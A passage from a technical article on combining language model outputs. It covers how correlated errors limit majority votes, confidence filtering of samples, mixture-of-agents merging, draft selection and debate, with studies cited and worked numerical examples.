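where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an accuracy of 0.8 and r = 0.5, the floor is 11.7%. They show that even the best possible rule for combining the votes can't go lower in this model, so log-odds weights can't remove the floor either.

### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. Among the 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

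This measure differs from error correlation because it leaves out how often two models miss the same questions. A designer needs both measures when a question has more than two options, because wrong answers can outvote the right one if they land on the same option but seldom do if they scatter over several.

Models matched more often when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore bring less variety than it seems to.

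Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the RewardBench test. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

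| Judges | Average accuracy | Mean error correlation | Effective number of voters | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, from five small open models with two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Three frontier models from three companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

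The three frontier judges had the fewest effective votes and the highest accuracy. Adding weaker models more than doubled the number of effective votes but lowered accuracy. On a second test, of response safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the frontier panel 68.0%. The frontier models had a much smaller lead over the weaker ones on that test, so the weaker judges' different errors helped more. A designer shouldn't choose a group by its number of effective votes alone.

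Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The nine models' votes carried as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one set, their majority was right 72.0% of the time, although a simulation of independent models with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% on that set and beat the majority on the other two. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by more elaborate estimates of each model's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

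A panel whose errors are highly correlated can still outperform each of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations had a mean error correlation of 0.36, making it equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge.

A majority vote can miss many answers that individual models get right. On the Colombian law test, the vote was six points less accurate than the best model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the fifteen models was right. Manrique and colleagues also found that the models' answers clustered more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because two accurate models often agree on the right answer.

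### The limit set by joint failure

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same question. If this joint failure rate is β, a system that outputs one of its members' answers can't be right more than 1 − β of the time. The limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes and systems that pick one model for each question. It doesn't apply to a model that writes a new answer from several drafts. Abstention can help the group choose better among the answers it has, but it can't raise the limit, because removing an agent never adds a right answer.

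On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. The best model answered 83.6% correctly, so choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 11.2 points higher than the best model. On 63 programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five.

On each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Models can guess the right option on a multiple-choice test, so such tests may understate how often a group will fail together on open questions.

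Error correlation alone is not enough to determine β. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 20% of questions, and any two are both wrong on 8%, so every pair has an error correlation of 0.25. If the shared errors all fall on the same questions, all three agents are wrong on 8% and the majority is right on 92%. With the same individual accuracies and correlations, the majority is right on only 76% if exactly two agents are wrong whenever errors are shared.

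The gap also appeared in the mathematics results. A copula fitted to the models' accuracies and correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of problems, less than half the actual rate. Chen also warns against using ordinary error correlation in the copula instead of the correlation between hidden scores, a mistake that made the prediction 32 times too low.

Chen tested whether mixing different models helps by comparing two groups of similar quality. One drew on six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and an error correlation of 0.42. The other used repeated samples from the best model, with an error correlation of 0.80. With three answers each, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points over 60 ways of splitting the data, and it was ahead in every split. On the mathematics problems, where the mixed models had an error correlation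 of 0.59, the mixed group led by 2.0 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Different errors help a group only if its members are close enough in accuracy. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, which were not matched for quality, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

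### Repeated samples and varied prompts

Samples from one model are usually more correlated than answers from different models. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) sampled 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Error correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 samples from one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.53 independent votes. With more samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong.

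For questions with two outcomes, they prove that voting can change a model's accuracy by at most

2 × p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ).

When each sample has an accuracy of 0.8 and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, voting can raise accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, however many samples vote. Most of the models had to answer before explaining themselves, and their accuracy changed by no more than one point in either direction when the number of samples went from one to 30. The two models that reasoned first gained 2.8 and 7.2 points.

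Giving samples different prompts, which might make their errors less alike, made little difference to scores in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026). The paper tested this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems attempt 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The standard system sampled the open model gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem with the same prompt and solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With three mixtures of prompts, which told some samples to start with small cases or to work backwards, the model solved 40, 40 and 38.

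Each mixture ran only once, and the standard system's score typically varied by 1.7 problems between runs, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. When all eight samples used one of the alternative prompts, scores were between 36 and 39. Weaker prompts may have cancelled any benefit from greater variety. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with eight samples, lowered the score by about eight problems, far more than any change of prompt did.

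Nitarach also concludes that the samples' errors were already uncorrelated, but the calculation can't support this. It estimates correlation separately for each problem, using the share of right answers on that problem as the accuracy. When N samples include both right and wrong answers, the formula simplifies to −1 / (N − 1) whatever the model does, which is −0.143 for eight samples. A designer has to measure correlation across many problems, because shared errors show up as some problems that most samples get wrong and others that most get right.

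### Model families

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and those within a family had related architecture and training. On the main test, the average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters.

Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, so a mistake they all shared got at least five votes. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. An accuracy-weighted vote scored 0% on those questions. When Bugaud first combined the models within each family and then took a vote among the families, the score on them rose to 26%.

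However, the family vote also gave weak families more influence. It lost 1.5 points on a group of easier questions that made up 48% of the test. These losses slightly outweighed the gains, according to the paper's breakdown. A milder correction reduced the weight of each model in a large family and raised the weight of families with a strong member. It beat the accuracy-weighted vote on all three tests, by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

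Model family is only a rough guide to shared errors. Errors among the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were more correlated within families (0.53) than across them (0.34). But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same company and those from different companies.

### When redundant agents should abstain

Suppose three agents with accuracy 0.8 always give the same answer, and two weaker agents make independent errors. The best choice of voters depends on how accurate the weaker two are.

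| Who votes | Group right, weaker agents at 0.7 | Group right, weaker agents at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| The three identical agents | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| One identical agent and both weaker agents | 82.6% | 74.4% |

If all five vote, the identical agents win every time, so the other two have no effect on the result. When those two are each right with probability 0.7, the group does best if two of the identical agents abstain. The remaining three then make independent errors, and the weaker pair's squared odds of 5.4 exceed the strong agent's odds of 4. A designer who ranked the agents by accuracy and had the lowest two abstain would miss this improvement.

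If the weaker two agents are each 0.6 accurate, their squared odds are only 2.25, so both should abstain. The designer then needs to run only one of the identical agents, since the other two add cost but no accuracy.

Agents are rarely perfect copies of each other, and those that are partial copies should often still vote. If the three stronger agents give the same answer on a share c of questions and make independent errors on the rest, their error correlation is c. A vote of all five agents, with the weaker two each right with probability 0.7, is then right with probability 0.908 − 0.108c. If two of the stronger agents abstain, the probability is 0.826, which is better only when c is above 0.76. Eight of the 13 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič sampled had a correlation above 0.76 between their own samples, while the three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56.

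Correlation between newcomers also raises the accuracy they need. Suppose two agents with odds o and error correlation r join a panel with an odd number of members, which all have odds s. All other errors are independent. If q is the newcomers' accuracy, they are both right with probability q² + r × q(1 − q) and both wrong with probability (1 − q)² + r × q(1 − q). They improve the vote if

(o² + r × o) / (1 + r × o) > s.

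With r = 0, this is the squared-odds rule. With r = 1, the two newcomers act as one agent, which must be more accurate than an existing member.

| Accuracy of existing members | Cut-off at r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

### Noisy copies and negative weights

An agent can be accurate enough to vote and still add no information beyond what another agent has already given the group. Suppose a strong agent is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Two other agents read its answer and repeat it, but each reverses it at random 15% of the time. Each copier is right 78% of the time, above the cut-off of 75% for two independent voters joining an agent that is right 90% of the time. Two independent agents with 78% accuracy would raise the group's accuracy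 to 91.7%. The copiers lower it to 88.2%, because they overrule the strong agent only when both happen to reverse its answer, which is usually right.

When agents share errors, the best weight for one of them can be negative even if that agent is right more often than chance. Suppose each question contains a superficial cue that points to the right answer 60% of the time. Agent B always follows the cue. Agent A follows it on half the questions and otherwise uses its own evidence, which is right 90% of the time, so A is right 75% of the time. Agent C is right 80% of the time, independently of both.

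If A and B agree, A may have just followed the cue, and the odds that their shared answer is right are 2.6 to 1. If A disagrees with B, A must have used its own evidence, and the odds that A is right are 6 to 1. The odds that C is right are 4 to 1. So when A and C disagree, the group should choose the option that B rejects, following C if B sides with A and following A if B sides with C.

| Rule | Group right |
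|---|---|
| Equal vote of A, B and C | 73.8% |
| B abstains, and C's answer decides when A and C disagree | 80.0% |
| Majority vote with B's answer reversed | 81.2% |

Reversing B's vote gains only 1.2 points over having B abstain, and it works only if the designer is right about why the agents agree. If B later starts using real evidence, the reversal will turn its right answers into votes for the wrong option. Abstaining is usually safer unless the designer has a lot of data and checks it regularly.

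### Confident agents with the same misconception

A confidence threshold can remove the agents that would have corrected a shared mistake. Suppose four of seven agents answer a question correctly with 70% confidence, while the other three share a misconception and are 95% confident. A majority vote of all seven gives the correct answer. If agents below 75% confidence abstain, the remaining three vote unanimously for the wrong one.

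Calibrating each agent separately doesn't prevent shared errors. Three agents may each be right on 95% of the answers they give with 95% confidence. Among the questions they all answer this confidently, all three are wrong on about one in 8,000 if their errors are independent, but on one in 20 if they share the same misconceptions.

Shared errors also make unanimity weaker evidence than it looks. In one of Kohli's tests, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions but were right on only 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

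Comparing the agents' reasoning can recover some of the right answers that a vote loses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, looked for the points where the agents' arguments diverged and had a trained model judge the evidence on each side. On grade-school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, the method found the right answer 65% of the time. The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method needs at least one agent that avoided the mistake, so it would fail if a filter had already silenced the minority.

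### Choosing members by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, for questions with two answers and the best possible combining rule, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, they choose each new member by how much its answers add to those of the existing members. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The noisy copier at 0.78 provides 0.24 bits of information about the right answer by itself, but adds none once the strong agent has answered.

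If the pattern of errors doesn't depend on which answer is correct, the information a new member adds is

(information its answers give about the truth) − (overlap with the group's answers) + (overlap with the group's errors).

The last term has a plus sign because an error pattern can help the group interpret its members' answers, as B's votes did in the example with the cue. A selection rule that only penalizes overlap leaves out this benefit.

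Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on 12 models with 8,366 yes-or-no questions made from a medical exam dataset. They used 80% of the questions to choose the group's members and estimate the best way to combine their answers, and the rest to measure errors. The method started with the most accurate model, then added whichever model provided the most new information.

In one run, choosing models by information gave two OpenAI models with accuracies of 83.1% and 82.2%, then models from three other developers with accuracies of 77.4%, 76.3% and 72.9%. Choosing by accuracy put OpenAI models in the first four places. On average, groups of five had an error rate of 16.3% when chosen by information and 17.0% when chosen by accuracy. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in the run above, so the more varied group was only slightly more accurate than one model and needed five times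 as many queries.

Putting too much weight on variety also gave worse results. A version that penalized overlap but ignored shared errors chose a model with 66.8% accuracy as its third member, and the group's error rate leveled off at about 17.3%.

On general-knowledge questions, the method's lowest error rate was 14.1%, with six models, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. With all 13 models, the error rate rose to about 17%. The combining rule has to estimate how likely each answer is for every pattern of votes, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, many of which appear rarely or never in the data. Leaving models out can help even when their answers contain useful information, because the designer lacks the data to use it.

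### Measuring correlation before setting a threshold

Before setting a participation threshold or deciding how many votes an approval requires, the designer should measure how correlated the agents' errors are on the kind of questions they will face.

1. Give every candidate the same labeled questions and record every answer, even where the agent would abstain. Do this before the agents see one another's answers, because debate can create agreement of its own.

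2. Check the answer key wherever most of the strong agents miss a question. If three independent judges are right 94% of the time but 2% of the labels on two-option questions are wrong, the judges will appear to have an error correlation of about 0.21. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test turned out to contain an error.

3. Mark each answer as right or wrong, and calculate the error correlation for every pair of agents across all the questions. Also record how often all the agents are wrong, and how often two agents that both miss a question choose the same wrong option.

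4. Estimate the uncertainty by drawing many new samples of the questions, with replacement, and repeating the calculation on each. Kohli did this 10,000 times. Accurate agents need long tests because they make few errors to compare. With 400 questions, Hossain and colleagues could only place the three frontier judges' correlation between 0.42 and 0.68.

5. Look for clusters as well as the average. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. If a few agents are nearly identical, keep the most accurate one and test the group without the others.

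6. Repeat the calculation within each kind of question and level of difficulty. Agents can appear correlated simply because some questions are harder for everyone. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of it came from something other than the difficulty he had measured.

7. Set the threshold by counting the decisions that the candidates would change. Suppose two candidates would join a single agent, and on 400 yes-or-no questions they both disagree with it 43 times. If they are right on only 12 of those, they should abstain, even if each is accurate enough to pass the squared-odds rule.

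## Leaving weak samples and drafts out of ensembles and mixtures

In self-consistency, all the votes are samples from one model, so the designer can't use past accuracy to decide which should abstain and has to judge each sample by signs of confidence. In a mixture of agents, the drafts often come from models with different track records, but the thresholds for voting don't apply directly to a model that merges the drafts.

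### How a confidence filter works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, leave out weak samples in four steps:

1. The model answers the question many times, writing out its reasoning each time. The main tests used 512 samples.
2. The filter gives each sample a confidence score, using the probabilities the model assigned while writing.
3. It ranks the samples for that question and keeps either the top 10% or the top 90%.
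4. The remaining samples vote, and each vote counts in proportion to its score.

The score starts from single tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. If P₁ to Pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at one step, the confidence at that step is

C = −(log P₁ + … + log Pₖ) / k.

The average negative log probability across all possible tokens is high when the model strongly favors one token, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With three tokens and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.1, while 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give 1.1.

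Averaging confidence over the whole sample can hide one bad step among thousands of good ones, so Fu and colleagues also scored only the last 2,048 tokens, or only the least confident tenth of the passages. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) found in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* that confidence near the end of the reasoning generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence earlier on.

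The filter keeps a fixed share of the samples rather than every sample above a set confidence level. Keeping the top 10% of 512 samples leaves about 51 voters on every question, easy or hard, so the group never runs out of votes. The scores also don't need to be calibrated.

The next table compares a plain majority vote of 512 samples with a vote of only the top 10%, ranked by a score computed on each sample's last 2,048 tokens. The first four tests are mathematics contests, and the last is a set of graduate-level science questions.

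| Test | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7% → 93.3% | 85.3% → 89.4% | 96.7% → 97.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3% → 87.4% | 80.1% → 80.2% | 97.0% → 99.9% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2% → 93.3% | 93.3% → 91.2% | 86.7% → 89.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6% → 83.9% | 63.3% → 62.9% | 92.9% → 88.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.5% → 74.0% | 72.2% → 72.5% | not reported |

The average gain was 5.5 points for DeepSeek-8B but only 0.5 points for the other two models. AIME and HMMT have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The largest gain is about four problems and the largest loss about one. Fu and colleagues repeated every test 64 times, but always with the same problems and the same pool of samples, so the repeats don't show how the filter would do on new problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence in wrong answers and suggest the 90% cut as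 the safer choice.

Most of the gain came from dropping samples. When all 512 samples voted, weighted by average confidence, accuracy never rose by more than 0.4 points. A sample with 10% higher confidence than another gets only 10% more weight, which rarely changes the winning answer.

Filtering finished samples saves no computation, because the model has already written them. Fu and colleagues also tested a version that stops weak samples partway. It completes 16 samples first and uses them to set a minimum confidence, then abandons any later sample whose confidence falls below it. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 85% fewer tokens this way and was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the full vote.

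### Weighting samples instead of dropping them

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, keep every sample but change its weight. After each answer, the model rates the answer as 0 or 1, and the probability it gives to the 1 is the confidence score c. The sample's weight is then proportional to

exp(c / T),

where T is a number the designer tunes on labeled questions. A very large T gives all samples equal weight, and a T near zero lets the most confident sample decide alone. Tuning matters because a model's ratings of its own answers tend to be close together, and a small T spreads them out.

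In tests of nine open models on four sets of questions, ten weighted samples were as accurate as 18.6 equally weighted ones on average. Weighting therefore reduced the number of samples needed by 46%, or 32% without the adjustment by T. With the same number of samples, it raised accuracy by only 1.1% to 1.6% in relative terms, so the method is mainly useful for reaching the same accuracy with fewer samples. Self-ratings failed in Sakai and colleagues' delegation study, so a designer should test them before relying on them.

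To be useful here, a confidence score must rank different answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its samples for easy questions and 5% for hard ones, and its confidence scores match those figures exactly. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but every sample for a given question gets the same weight, so the vote doesn't change. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore took pairs of samples for the same question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher score.

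| Confidence signal | Calibration error | Right sample scored higher | Samples saved, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of rating itself correct | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated signal was the least useful for choosing among one model's own samples. For that choice, a designer should check how well the signal ranks the samples within each question. The designer still needs calibration to decide whether a model should vote alongside other models.

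### Why filtering gains little when samples share errors

A filter changes the result only if it removes enough votes from the leading answer. Suppose a right samples compete with b samples that agree on one wrong answer, and the filter keeps a share r of the right ones and a share s of the wrong ones. The right answer wins if

a × r > b × s.

If a confidence score ranks the right sample higher 62% of the time, and the scores of right and wrong samples follow bell curves of equal width, then keeping the more confident half of a large pool makes a losing right answer win only if it already has about 42% of the votes. Keeping the top tenth lowers that threshold to about 32%. If 10 of 160 samples are right and the other 150 agree on a wrong answer, the right answer wins only if the filter keeps right samples at more than 15 times the rate of wrong ones.

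In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) tested filtering in pools with different amounts of shared error. They trained four open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Every pool contained 160 samples per problem.

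| Source of the samples | Average gain from filtering |
|---|---|
| The untrained model | 0.51 points |
| Several adapters, each trained on a different part of the problems (a "thicket") | 0.53 points |
| One adapter, stopped early in training | 0.43 points |
| One adapter, fully trained on all the problems | 0.01 points |

The filter scored each sample by the average log probability of its tokens. It kept the top half, the top quarter or the single best sample from each voter's share of the pool, and the samples it kept had equal votes. Williams and colleagues used four fifths of each test's problems to choose the cut, then applied it to the remaining fifth. Using no filter was always an option.

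The fully trained adapter had the most correlated errors of the four. Training made single samples 0.7 to 9.7 points more accurate on every model, but it made the majority vote 1.7 to 4.8 points less accurate on three of the four models. Filtering the fully trained adapter's samples raised the pool's accuracy in six of 16 settings and lowered it in six others.

Williams and colleagues' explanation is that training left little dissent to filter. A filter helps only when the right answer is a close second, and shared errors make that less common. Right samples in this pool still typically scored higher than wrong ones, so the filter had some signal to use. But that signal may also have weakened with training, which would make the filter less helpful too.

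Half a point is a more cautious estimate of the gain from filtering than the best results in the contest table, because the five tests here had almost 3,000 problems and the researchers chose the cutoff without seeing the problems they scored it on. Filtering might gain more with models that reason at length, since the samples here were short and the score was an average over the whole sample. When samples share most of their errors, though, changing their source helps more than filtering them. A plain vote among the thickets' samples beat one among the fully trained adapter's samples by 3.3 points on average.

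### What a merging model can do with a weak draft

Suppose three agents write drafts about when a contract ends. Two give the date on the first page. The third, a weaker model, quotes a renewal clause from page 30. A vote would choose the date on the first page, while a model that merges the drafts can use the clause and follow the third draft. But if the weaker model had invented the clause, the quotation might look just as convincing. The merging model can also ignore the third draft, in which case the draft only adds computation.

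A weak draft therefore helps only if the merging model can tell when to follow it. With two independent drafts at 0.9 and 0.6, as in the opening case, only the weaker one is right on 6% of questions and only the stronger one on 36%. Let u be the probability that the merging model follows the weaker draft when it is right, and v the probability that it does so when it is wrong. Adding the weaker draft raises accuracy only if 0.06u is greater than 0.36v, so u must be more than six times v. In general, the condition is

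u / v > (odds of the stronger draft) / (odds of the weaker draft).

If the drafts are equally accurate, any ability to tell right drafts from wrong ones is enough. A merging model can also combine correct parts of several wrong drafts, so the joint-failure limit in the 67-model study need not apply to it.

### Drafts from one model or from several

Wang and colleagues introduced the mixture of agents in 2024 with six open models. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one written by GPT-4. The merged answers won 59.1% of comparisons. On their own, the best of the six models won 53.1% and the weakest won 25.4%.

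Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the merging model and the number of drafts the same, but took all six drafts from the best model and left out the five weaker ones. This raised the win rate by 6.6 points, to 65.7%. Wang and colleagues had also tried taking all the drafts from one model and got a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that Wang's team used a weaker model.

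Li and colleagues then tried three small models, one general, one for coding and one for mathematics. The general model merged the drafts.

| Test | Best model alone | Best of 13 mixes | Six drafts from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Predicting what code does (CRUX) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

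In mathematics, asking the specialist once was better than having the general model merge the specialist's drafts. The general model alone is right on only 53.8% of these problems, so it probably made some good drafts worse. When the specialist merged its own drafts, it scored 69.8%.

Mixing did slightly better when the system had to handle all three kinds of question without knowing which was which. The best mix scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six drafts from the coding model, the best of the three models overall. Recognizing the kind of question and using only the right specialist's drafts would raise the score to 62.7%.

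Across more than 70 combinations, both the quality and the variety of the drafts improved the merged answer, but quality mattered more on all three tests. In mathematics, a one-standard-deviation increase in the drafts' average accuracy went with a gain of 4.7 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in their variety went with a gain of 2.8 points.

One experiment comes close to testing whether a particular agent should abstain. Li and colleagues merged 30 drafts from the general model on MMLU, then added drafts from a second model. The result rose by around 2% when the second model was about as accurate as the first, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was five points less accurate.

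Developers can also train a model to merge drafts better. In *From Drafts to Answers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to turn several drafts into one answer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.5% when it answered directly and 41.3% when it merged its own drafts. A model that merges better may be able to use drafts that the designer previously had to leave out.

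### Choosing one draft instead of merging

A judge can also pick one draft and discard the rest. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, measure how well it does so with a number they call selector quality:

s = (quality of the chosen draft − average quality of all drafts) / (quality of the best draft − average quality of all drafts).

All three qualities are averages over many questions. A random choice gives s = 0, and always finding the best draft gives s = 1. A mix of models beats the best single model if s is above

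s* = (quality of the best model alone − average quality of all drafts) / (quality of the best draft − average quality of all drafts).

Suppose the best model scores 80 alone, the mixed drafts average 70, and the best draft for each question averages 90. The threshold for selector quality is then 0.5. A judge with a selector quality of 0.4 would pick answers that average 78, so the designer should use the best model alone.

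The same reasoning applies to adding a weaker model. If its drafts lower the average by four points and raise the best draft by one, adding it improves the result only if s > 4(1 − s), that is, if the selector quality s is above 0.8.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, fiction and policy questions, and compared the group's answer on each with a single response from Claude Opus. The judges who picked the drafts also scored the results, which inflated some win rates, so the researchers repeated the scoring with two independent judges.

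| Three drafts from | How the group answered | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked one draft | 81% | 61% |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The three models voted for a draft | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet merged the drafts | 18% | 31% |
| Claude Opus, three times | Judges picked one draft | 51% | 50% |
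| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges picked one draft | 93% | 73% |

Merging did worst under both sets of judges, but this may be partly because Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote the merged answers. The advantage of a mix is also uncertain, because the baseline was always Opus. If GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at some of these tasks, a designer might have gained as much by using that model alone.

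The last row is surprising because Claude Haiku is a much weaker model than GPT-5.4, which it replaced. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak draft makes the best one easier to recognize. They hadn't planned this comparison and call it exploratory. It also can't show whether Haiku should have abstained, because they didn't test Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a third model.

### Weaker agents with different tools

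*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that weaker members can help. Its 15 agents ran on the same model but had different instructions and tools. Some only reasoned in text, while others ran code, searched the web or did both. The agents read one another's answers and revised their own for at least two rounds, then voted.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this group averaged 72.3% on three sets of difficult questions. Merging repeated drafts from strong agents scored 69.8% at a similar cost, and the best competing method scored 70.3%. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, the group scored 5.1 points higher than the best competing method.

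The 15 agents included the plain model without tools, Chen and colleagues' example of a weak agent. Even so, asking all 15 once per round worked better than asking one strong agent 15 times or three strong agents five times each. Adding more kinds of agent beyond about 12 brought negligible gain.

Tools seem to explain part of the benefit. Groups that could use both code and search found more right answers than groups with only one of these tools, even though their members started out about equally accurate. An agent that runs a calculation or finds a document has evidence that the others lack. Different prompts alone don't provide such evidence, and they made little difference in Nitarach's mathematics tests.

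Choosing the right answer remained difficult. For 65% or more of the 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, at least one agent had the right answer, but the group's accuracy leveled off at about 34%. Chen and colleagues also tried selecting answers by token confidence, as *Deep Think with Confidence* does, and saw no significant difference.

### When a mix is worth using

These results are compatible if a weaker model's drafts help only when they contain something the other drafts lack and the system can recognize it. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, the weakest drafters were far behind the best one and had no tools or documents of their own, so the merging model would have needed to be very good at spotting their rare advantages. The agents in *TUMIX* shared one underlying model but had different evidence, so their disagreements were more useful.

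If the drafts differ greatly in quality, the designer should start with repeated drafts from the best model. Mixing models becomes more attractive if they are about equally good, if they have different tools, or if the answers are easy to check, for example by running tests. If the quality gap is large and the answers can't be checked, the weaker models should abstain.

### Deciding which drafts to leave out

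1. Collect a few hundred labeled questions that match the system's actual work, and save every draft along with the final answer. For open-ended tasks, use judges who take no part in picking or merging the drafts.

2. Measure two baselines: one answer from the best model, and several drafts from that model with the same merging model or judge. If a mix can't beat both, leave the other models out.

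3. Take out one model at a time and put an extra draft from the best model in its place. The number of drafts then stays the same, so any change comes from who wrote them.

4. Count the answers that changed. Suppose that on 400 questions, removing a model corrects 24 answers and spoils 10. That is a gain of 3.5 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. Run the unchanged group twice as well, to see how many answers change when nobody leaves.

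5. Read the cases in which only the removed model was right. If the merging model ignored those drafts, try a stronger merging model or a judge before dropping the drafter for good.

6. Repeat the comparison for each kind of question.

7. For repeated samples from one model, compare several cuts, including no cut at all. Choose the cut on one set of questions and test it on another.

Some problems show up only after the system is in use. If the final answer is often wrong when most of the drafts are right, the merging model is turning good drafts into wrong answers, and removing more drafters won't fix that. If some questions used to get one right draft and now get none, the designer has removed an agent with evidence the others lack. If the samples that pass a confidence filter agree more often but are not right more often, this suggests that the filter is keeping a shared mistake.

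## Who should speak and who should vote in a debate

When a designer leaves a model's draft out of a mixture, the group loses both the model's answer and its evidence. A debate can separate the two, because agents read one another's messages and revise their answers before they vote. An agent can withhold an argument or a document, keep its answer after reading the others' messages, or abstain from the final vote, and each of these choices needs its own rule.

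### Three ways to hold back

Suppose again, as in the opening case, that each weaker agent knows the answer to 20% of questions and guesses on the rest, but now its knowledge comes from a document it can share. Any agent that reads such a document gets the answer right.

| | All three vote | Only the strong agent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agents keep their documents to themselves | 79.2% | 90.0% |
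| Weaker agents share their documents | 80.8% | 93.6% |

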